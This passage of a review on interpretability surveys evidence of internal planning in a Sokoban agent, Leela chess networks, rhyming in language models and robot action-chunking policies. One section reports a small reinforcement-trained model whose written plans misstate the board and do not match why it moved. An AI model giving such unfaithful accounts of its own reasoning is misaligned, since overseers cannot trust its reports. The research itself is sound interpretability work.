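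| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random ones in every case, although the random probes' results varied so widely that their averages are only rough. The researchers marked a direction on just one square of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. When they redrew the arrows after an intervention, the plan itself had changed to follow the long route.

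These levels were simple and made by hand. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran tests at thousands of moments in difficult standard levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps ahead. Using it to impose a particular new direction on a box worked 49.3% of the time, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5% of the time. Interventions with the probe for the agent's own steps worked much less often, at 7.1% and 20.7%. If the researchers imposed a poor route and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

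### Path channels

A probe combines many numbers, so it shows that a plan is present but not how the network stores or builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. Of the 96 channels in the network's three layers, many each represent a single direction of movement. In a "box right" channel, for example, strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The paper calls the channels that hold the plan *path channels*.

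| Type of channel | Number | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where boxes will go, one direction per channel |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will go, one direction per channel |
| Combined path | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the positions of targets |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

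The first three types make up the 59 path channels. Some are short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten moves, and others are long-term channels, which cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is finished, then moves it to a short-term channel.

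To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information a group of channels carried over from earlier moves but let the network recompute the channels' values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

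Researchers also changed the channels directly at 10,000 moments to try to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box-movement channels, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes, and 53.2% of the time with the agent-movement channels, compared with 20.7%. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was. Changing the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels hold only one move.

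### Building a small plan

Suppose a box stands on the first square of an empty row and its target is the fifth. The box needs four pushes to the right, from squares one, two, three and four. In a slightly simplified version of what the DRC does, the plan takes shape like this:

1. Kernels that read the board detect the box and the target. They activate the "box right" channel at square one, where the first push will happen, and at square four, where the last one will.
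2. A forward kernel extends the path from square one to square two, because a box pushed right from square one ends up on square two.
3. At the same time, a backward kernel extends the path from square four to square three, because a box on square four must have come from there.
4. The two halves now meet, and negative values at the target and at any walls stop the path from running on.

The forward kernel encodes what a push does to a box, which is part of what a world model would contain. The DRC still counts as model-free because this part emerged in training and was not built in.

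Other kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path in a straight line, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network chose between two routes for a box whose target was below it and to its right. The box could go down and then right, or right and then down. At first, the network activated both routes about equally and extended them from both ends. But the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, and this broke the tie while the network was computing its second move. In a similar level, the researchers removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

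The faithful explanation of why the agent pushed the box down first is that a small imbalance in the weights favoured "down". An explanation that cited some advantage of going down would be false, even if it sounded sensible.

### Abandoning a path that fails

The same kernels let the network backtrack. On a 20-by-20 board, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a path grow backwards from a target to a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The straight kernels were stronger, so the path went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The network gave the square at the dead end a strong negative value. The negative value spread back along the path and weakened it as far as the junction. The other branch then took over and led to the solution.

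The researchers checked this explanation by making the negative values near the dead end positive. The network then kept the failed path and tried to connect it through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan faded next to a negative value. The change stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

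An explanation of a network should also help people predict the effects of changing it. The DRC learned on 10-by-10 boards and often fails on much larger ones because activation fades as a path gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger kernels should sustain activation along long paths. They replaced the network's final stage, which accepts only one board size, with a small probe that reads the next move. They then multiplied the weights that update the stored values by a constant, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level it had previously failed. The constant is 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in the appendix. The lower value is more plausible because the appendix also shows a plan on a 40-by-40 board stuck in a loop at 1.4.

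### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker than the evidence for the other two parts. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a place where the network stored the value of each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network, unlike the Tug of War agent, does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

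The path channels suggest a simpler kind of evaluation. Routes compete by the strength of their activation, which targets increase and obstacles decrease. But the activations don't measure route length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short route meet sooner.

Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both needed two more squares to reach the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two. The network therefore detects that a route leads nowhere, which is a prediction about consequences, but it doesn't compare how good two workable routes are. Whether this counts as planning depends on how strictly one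 reads the definition.

### Objections

The DRC is not a purely reactive policy, because it remembers earlier moves and computes for three ticks before each new one. It depends on this memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its main stored values with their averages, the network solved no levels. Finding plans in the DRC therefore shows that an agent can be model-free without being reactive, because training can produce a planner that nobody designed. It doesn't show that reactive policies contain plans.

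Planning may not require memory, though. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a network that computes each move from the current board alone, and Taufeeque and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper that a ResNet had a plan that affects its behaviour. A ResNet has many layers, so it could form a plan from scratch in a single pass. The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC.

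Bush and colleagues also decided in advance what to probe for, and a probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. The path-channel work partly avoids this problem because its researchers inspected every channel, including those that fitted no label. But they had read the earlier work and knew what a plan might look like.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a more independent check. Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents the game, a trained network and the question of whether it forms plans, but withheld the original results and cut off internet access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. They generally probed for similar things to Bush and colleagues, but did not discover that plans grow from both ends.

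This support is weaker than it looks. The agents were asked to look for plans, Chung was one of Bush's co-authors, and the language models behind the agents may have been trained on the original paper. Recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because other research systems using the same kinds of models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

The account of the DRC is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, although they think these matter little. They cannot explain how the network determines when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes which plan it selects. Someone reading the path channels could therefore see where each box is going but not always which one will move next. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, but four separately trained networks developed similar channels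 and kernels.

Sokoban also makes plans unusually easy to find. Every move happens on a square, and the DRC has a matching position for every square, so researchers can guess where it would represent each step of a plan. A robot arm doesn't move on a grid, and a network controlling one might spread a plan across its activations in a form that researchers wouldn't think to look for. Bush and colleagues found early signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but that game also uses a grid. They leave open whether ordinary networks learn to plan in other kinds of environment.

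### What a person could learn from the plan

These findings refute the general claim that a model-free policy has no plan to explain. A person can see what the DRC will do next from arrows that show its planned pushes for each box, and may be able to see why it avoided a corridor by watching the route through it appear and then fade. People can use a planner's search tree to answer the same kinds of question. Interventions on the path channels change what the agent does, so an explanation based on these channels is much more likely to be faithful than one based on a surrogate model.

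But the plan is least reliable at the start of a level, when it is still changing and a fatal push is most likely. No one has yet tested whether the arrows help people predict the agent's moves. The explanation took specialists years to produce, and it applies to one kind of network playing one game. Other model-free agents may or may not plan internally, even though they have no built-in planner, and finding out requires examining them.

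## Testing for look-ahead in chess and language models

The Sokoban-playing network keeps its plan in memory from one move to the next. The *policy network* in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, has no memory and chooses each move in a single pass from the current position. The full engine also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, but the policy network reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess without it.

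In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that this policy network looks ahead to later moves. It is a 15-layer *transformer*, a network that processes its input as a list of items and passes information between them. Here, the items are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has its own activations in every layer, so researchers can study what the network stores at a square, much as they did in Sokoban.

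The network learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run. Unlike the Sokoban network, it therefore had a planner to copy. It could have copied the planner by learning to look ahead, or by learning what good moves usually look like.

### Copying activations from one position into another

Chess players can often find a good move by habit, so Jenner and colleagues chose positions where habit was unlikely to be enough. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that the main Leela network got wrong, because they could not know which line to look for in it. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

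In one position, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about the rook's move, the third in the sequence, before it moves the knight.

*Activation patching* can show whether the network needs such information. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on an altered copy, in which they had changed one piece or square. They picked changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the winning move became less likely, the original activations had held information that the network needed. The researchers measured the effect as a drop in log odds:

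$$\text{effect}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Here p is the probability of the winning move before patching and p′ is its probability afterwards.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the altered square or the first move's destination also had a large effect, as one would expect. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

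A transformer passes information between squares through *attention heads*. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much one square receives from another. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

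Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The network apparently computes what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet.

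Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that compares the activations at two squares:

$$P(t_3=y\mid t_1)\propto\exp\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}\right)$$

Here t₁ and t₃ are the squares where the first and third moves land, h is the activations at a square, and U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square for the third move 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right 15% of the time.

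This is good evidence of look-ahead, but the positions were unusual. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because the first player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. A network that had memorised typical checkmating patterns might also store something important at h4, although memorisation is a harder way to explain the results for the piece-movement heads.

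Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

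### Tracing a decision through the whole network

Jenner and colleagues tested particular squares and heads because they expected to find future moves there. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace everything that contributes to a move. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network that solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles without search.

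Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network stores many concepts in overlapping patterns. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a simpler stand-in for each of the two main parts of every layer. Each stand-in has a dictionary of 16,384 *features* and can use only 30 of them at any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight is here" or "our bishop can reach this square".

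To explain a move, the researchers remove features from the network's activations one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the move's probability most. They draw an arrow between two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than a tenth. The resulting graph is the move's *reasoning pathway*.

Lin and colleagues' main example is a position that the network gets wrong. White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They changed parts of the pathway, and in one case the board itself, to see what the checkmate depended on.

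| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut three links that carry the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Push the three bishop features strongly the other way | 0.7% |
| Make h7 appear to be defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Remove only the feature that detects a pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The bishop and rook results make sense to a chess player. If the rook really defended h7, the capture would not be checkmate. The effect of the g2 pawn is stranger, since the pawn has no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues suggest that it makes White's queen and king look safe, so the network is less likely to attack. Their evidence is weak, because changing the feature linked to the queen's safety raised the checkmate's probability by less than four percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by 63.

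A checkmate in one move also requires no look-ahead beyond the move itself. Longer lines appear only in a few additional examples, one of which has the same knight sacrifice and rook checkmate as Jenner and colleagues' puzzle. The pathway for the knight's move contains features for a rook attack on h4, and these feed back to g6, where the knight lands. The pathway also contains the black pawn's defence of g6. This fills a gap left by Jenner and colleagues, who had found little sign of the opponent's reply and didn't know why.

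A small effect from patching one component is weak evidence that the network doesn't need the information. In the bishop example, the network carries the bishop's control of h7 in three different layers, so cutting one link does little even though the information is essential.

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's top two moves, using the 100 most influential features for each. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, but only about three when the network was confident. The network therefore processes candidate moves largely separately and at the same time. To show that it compares where the moves lead, the researchers would also have to find later moves in both pathways, which this measure doesn't test for.

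The stand-ins reproduce most of the variation in the original layers, but in places only a little over 60% of it, so a pathway can leave out something important.

### Winning moves that the network drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. They applied a *logit lens* to the same network that Jenner and colleagues used. This technique shows which move the network would choose if the layers after a certain point contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. By similar criteria, the network solved 23,601 puzzles.

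Look-ahead still occurred in the dropped puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, the third move's destination was again unusually important, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of the dropped puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

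Most of the dropped solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. When they shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the dropped puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

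This preference is probably useful in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, adding the last layer raised the rating from 1,670 to 2,268. The researchers don't know exactly how the network implements the preference, but their results show that finding a look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict a move.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model has the form of a reactive policy. It maps the text so far to the next *token*, which is a word or part of one, then adds that token to the text and repeats. Rhyme is a convenient test of whether the model considers later words. The model could produce the same couplet either by choosing the rhyming word first and writing towards it, or by starting the line without one and looking back at the previous line when a rhyme is due.

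In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyming word before it writes the line. They traced features through the model with tools like those Lin and colleagues later used for chess. The evidence suggested that the model holds the choice at the line break.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let it write the second. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's final word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appeared.

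In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes placed at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency, so the result is not a general property of text. But the activations at the line break might contain the rhyme simply because the model attends to the previous word there, even if nothing later in the model uses it.

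To find out, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme. For example, they might replace activations from a line ending in "doom" with those from one ending in "dread", and count a success if the second line then ended in a word like "bed". They patched either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

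| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. In the other 13 models, patching there succeeded at most 7% of the time. Most of these models seem to use the original word directly when they produce the rhyme, which a reactive rule can also do.

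In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, but patching the path through all five produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. Both rates come from only five pairs of first lines, so they are imprecise. A different intervention, tested on many more prompts, also worked at the line break in Gemma-3-27B but not in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

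The patching experiment shows that Gemma-3-27B selects a rhyming sound in advance, but not necessarily a particular word. Even a word chosen in advance is closer to a goal than to a plan, because it fixes the end of the line but not the words before it. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires a sequence of future actions.

Some researchers define planning more loosely. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, count a model as planning if they can decode information about upcoming text from its activations, whether or not the model uses that information. From the activations of a three-billion-parameter Llama model at a paragraph break, they could predict the next paragraph about as well as if they had seen its first five tokens. By this definition, the larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models plan their rhymes, even though changing the supposed plan has almost no effect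 on what they write.

### Written look-ahead that gets the board wrong

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they act, as some robot policies do. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used rewards to train three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play noughts and crosses. After training, the best model chose an optimal move on about three-quarters of boards, up from 8%. It sometimes wrote a plan several moves long, but the plan could be wrong about the board even when the move was optimal.

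In one example, the model played O and had two empty squares left. It wrote that taking one of them would make X block in the centre and lead to a forced win for O. But X already held the centre and could win in either empty square. O would lose whichever square it took, so both moves counted as optimal. In a second example, the model miscounted the pieces and the empty squares, but four of the six possible moves were optimal anyway.

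A third example is easier to interpret because only one move was optimal. The model won by taking the centre, which completed the middle row, but its written explanation cited a diagonal on which O held a corner. The explanation is clearly not faithful, although a win in one move needs no look-ahead. Nagar and Tan give only a few such examples and do not report how often they occur.

Nagar and Tan's measurements of the activations are stronger evidence. Before the best model wrote anything, a probe could tell only moderately well whether the player had a forced win or needed to block. The probe scored 0.69 before training and 0.68 afterwards, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model became much better at the game, but this strategic information did not become easier to read from its activations. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to use facts already stated in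 the prompt more. However, they measured activations only at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed look-ahead that develops while the model writes.

### Knowing the better move and choosing another

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a task much like the grid robot's. Each model had to cross a five-by-five grid with obstacles within 24 moves. It could see only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt listed what it had seen earlier. The models reached the goal on 13% to 58% of maps and often went back and forth between the same cells.

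Luo and colleagues trained a probe to read the value of each possible move from the activations. They defined a move's value by the length of the shortest route to the goal on the map seen so far, treating unseen cells as open. The table compares the probe's best move with the model's choice.

| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
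| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Almost every time a model chose badly, a probe could identify a better move from the model's activations. The probe also did well when an obstacle forced a detour, so it was not relying only on the direction of the goal. In a simulated online shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in about 40% to 44% of cases.

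The probe's success doesn't prove the models computed these values. The activations also contained a very accurate map, and a probe trained on the correct values might combine facts about the map in a way the models never do. In line with this, pushing the activations in the direction the probe reads had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices.

In a second method, Luo and colleagues measured how activations normally change when the value of an action changes, then added that change to the activations. This influenced choices more consistently than their first method, especially in later layers, and raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452. The information that a probe reads most easily may therefore not be in the form that the model uses to act.

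Even if the models did use these values, they would not necessarily be planning, any more than the grid robot that stores Q-values is.

### When a represented future is a plan in use

Interventions, unlike probes, can show that a network uses information about the future, and replacing that information is a better test than damaging it. When Jenner and colleagues patched the activations at the square of the third move, Leela became less likely to play the winning move, but damaging any information it needed could have had that effect. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers wrote a different route into the network and the agent followed it. A similar test in chess would write in a different third move and check whether Leela switches to the first move that prepares it.

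A plan can also influence a network without determining what it does. In one of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela gave the winning sacrifice a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the single link that carries information back from the third move lowered this to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still affecting the output, but other influences outweighed it. A display of the sacrifice and the checkmate that follows would accurately show what the network had computed but mispredict its next move.

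## Robot policies that output short action sequences

Leela's policy network outputs one move at a time, so researchers have to look inside it for information about later moves. Many robot policies output a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, which an engineer can print before the robot moves. A chunk covers a few seconds at most and consists of numbers such as joint angles, so a bystander can learn little from it about what the robot is trying to do. The most general of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Some newer models also write out their intentions in ordinary language.

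### From an image to a chunk

A vision-language-action model has three main parts, which *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls perception, brain and action. In π0.5, a widely studied model from the company Physical Intelligence, the first part turns each camera image into a list of tokens. The second, a language model that can also process images, combines these tokens with the instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket". The third, the *action expert*, is a smaller network that uses the second part's activations to produce the movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) gives the sizes of the three parts as 400 million, 2.6 billion and 300 million parameters.

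The action expert produces its chunk by *flow matching*. In training, a program mixes a chunk x₁ from a human demonstration with random noise x₀:

$$x_s=(1-s)\,x_0+s\,x_1$$

The mixture is pure noise when s is 0 and the real chunk when s is 1. The network receives the mixture along with the images and the instruction, and it learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the real chunk. On the robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts. This generates all the actions in the chunk together, whereas other models, such as OpenVLA, generate an action one token at a time, as a language model generates text.

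A chunk is a plan, since the robot holds the sequence before carrying it out. It is unclear whether producing a chunk counts as planning, because π0.5 has no component designed to predict a chunk's outcome. Flow matching revises the chunk several times to bring it closer to what a demonstrator would probably have done, rather than to improve its predicted outcome. The model could still have learned to evaluate consequences internally, as the Sokoban network partly did.

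### How much of the chunk to run

A robot usually carries out only the first part of a chunk, then replaces the rest with a new chunk computed from new images. In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the length of this first part for π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. As they lengthened it, the success rate rose and then fell.

Long stretches make the robot slow to react. Short ones make it inconsistent, because successive chunks can follow different strategies. If the demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, one chunk may start left and the next may turn right. Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Each change of chunk costs c, and the error within a chunk of e actions grows as ke log e. Over L actions, the total is

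$$\frac{L}{e}\left(c+k\,e\log e\right)$$

which is smallest when e is about c/k. If changing chunks costs ten times k, the robot should run ten actions at a time. The formula for the error is an assumption, so this shows only that a best length can exist.

Wang and colleagues also found that every action in a chunk draws on the same parts of the images and instruction with nearly the same weights, so the later actions depend on information that is going out of date. Their program uses the attention between actions to estimate how much of each chunk can be trusted. On a real robot, it used longer stretches while the arm reached for a cube and shorter ones while it grasped or placed it. A displayed chunk would therefore be a more reliable forecast while the arm crosses open space than during contact, when a person nearby may most want to know what comes next.

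If the robot computes a new chunk at every step, it has several proposed actions for the current step, each based on an image taken at a different time. Temporal ensemble, which Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Hirota and colleagues later used in their trees, averages these proposals. But if some proposals go left around an obstacle and others go right, the average can lead straight into it. In *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead use rewards to train a small network to pick one proposal. This raised success rates on several tasks, but it lets the robot switch chunks at any step, so no single chunk shows what the robot will do. An optional penalty in training discourages such switches.

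### Acting on old observations

Most large robot policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, and chunking usually makes them much more successful. One common explanation is that the robot benefits from committing to a consistent sequence. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, August 2026) tested this explanation with *delayed policies*, which act on old observations but never commit to a sequence.

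They trained a network to output chunks of 20 actions. With a delay of five steps, the robot at step 100 gives the network the image from step 95 and carries out the sixth action in the resulting chunk. At step 101, it does the same with the image from step 96, so each action comes from a different chunk. If the benefit came from committing to a chunk, the delayed policy should have lost it.

On Libero-90, a set of 90 LIBERO tasks with 50 demonstrations each, it did better than chunking. The table shows success rates on Libero-90 and some other simulated tasks, using the best chunk length or delay for each.

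| Tasks | One action, current image | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Across Libero-90, the image from ten steps earlier, about half a second, gave the best prediction of the demonstrator's action. One reason an older image can be more useful than a newer one is that people pause. In a task that involves opening a drawer, the demonstrators stopped for several steps when the gripper reached the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy given only the current image can't distinguish the start of the pause from its end. An image from before the pause shows when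 the arm arrived.

The other reason is that a robot's mistakes take it into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes further mistakes. An older image comes from a time when the robot had drifted less. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, small errors can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ over H steps if the policy acts on the current state. With either a delay or a chunk of k steps, the growth is at most in proportion to

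$$(k+1)^{H/k}$$

For 20 steps and a k of 10, the first factor is about a million and the second is about 121. The proof assumes that movement is smooth and has no randomness, and that the network predicts k steps ahead as well as it predicts one step ahead.

On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay performed much worse than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that chunking has a further benefit there, because a network that outputs chunks learns to predict each action from images taken at many different times beforehand, and so works like a group of slightly different predictors. To use all of these predictors without executing chunks, they chose a new delay at random at every step, which closed most of the gap. On a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each of three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, a fixed delay again generally performed worse than chunking, while random delays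 matched or beat it.

These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies matched chunking only when the researchers treated each block of five actions as a single action. Committing to a sequence seems to help at that speed, though each block lasts only about a tenth of a second. People probably adjust their movements less often than that, so neighbouring actions in a demonstration belong together. At lower speeds, a robot that takes each action from a different chunk can do about as well as one that follows its chunks, so the success of chunking is not evidence that the robot needs a plan.

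### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) also looked for something more like a plan inside these models. They asked whether a model's activations represent a task, such as picking up the soup, or only a path through space. They recorded π0.5's activations while it did one task, then ran it in a different scene with a different instruction. At every step, they replaced the activations for all 50 actions of the chunk, in two layers of the action expert, with the recorded ones. The model would repeat the old movement if these activations represented only a path, but might adapt to the new scene if they represented the task.

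The robot repeated the movement from the first task. With the pattern injected, its movement was closer to the first task's than to the second's in 99.6% of the steps where the two could be told apart. The abstract describes this figure as a share of 1,968 episodes, but the paper's formula counts steps. The robot completed the second task in only 2.6% of episodes. Injecting a random pattern of the same size had no more effect than chance. When the researchers matched the two tasks by stage of movement, the share of steps closer to the first task was still 94.4%.

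Results were less clear for other models. The rate was 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. It was 99.8% for X-VLA, but that excludes the 60% of steps that were too close to call.

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real arm with π0.5 and two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking one block on another. The table shows how often the arm did the task it had *not* been told to do.

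| Injected activations | Stacked blocks instead of moving the toy | Moved the toy instead of stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| From the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the injection, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air or whatever was there. They conclude that the action expert holds movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

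The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The two layers are the last of the expert's 18, so the model has almost no computation left to adapt the recorded activations to the new scene. Overwriting these layers at every step may be nearly the same as playing back the recorded movements. The random patterns don't rule this out, because they contain no recorded movement to play back. Without the injection, the arm went to the moved object, so the complete policy was using its cameras to decide where to reach. Tests that change only the scene give better evidence that these models depend on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite one in which slightly moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate to at most 38%.

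Their other results suggest that a model's goal is stored in its vision-language part. In SmolVLA, overwriting that part usually made the arm stall, while overwriting the action expert sent it to the wrong place. In four of five models, an edit to the vision-language part restored the right task when there was no instruction. The vision-language part is therefore probably the place to look for what the robot is trying to do, and the action expert is probably the place to look for how the arm will move.

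The instruction may explain less of a policy's behavior than people expect. π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 attempts when told *not* to do it. It needed the instruction most when the scene allowed several tasks. In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 and a newer GR00T model were highly sensitive to swapping directions such as "left" and "right" or deleting the instruction, but much less sensitive to naming an object that wasn't in the scene. The study compared predicted movements with recorded ones, so it shows which words affect the output but not whether the models understand them.

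### Reading and steering a robot's activations

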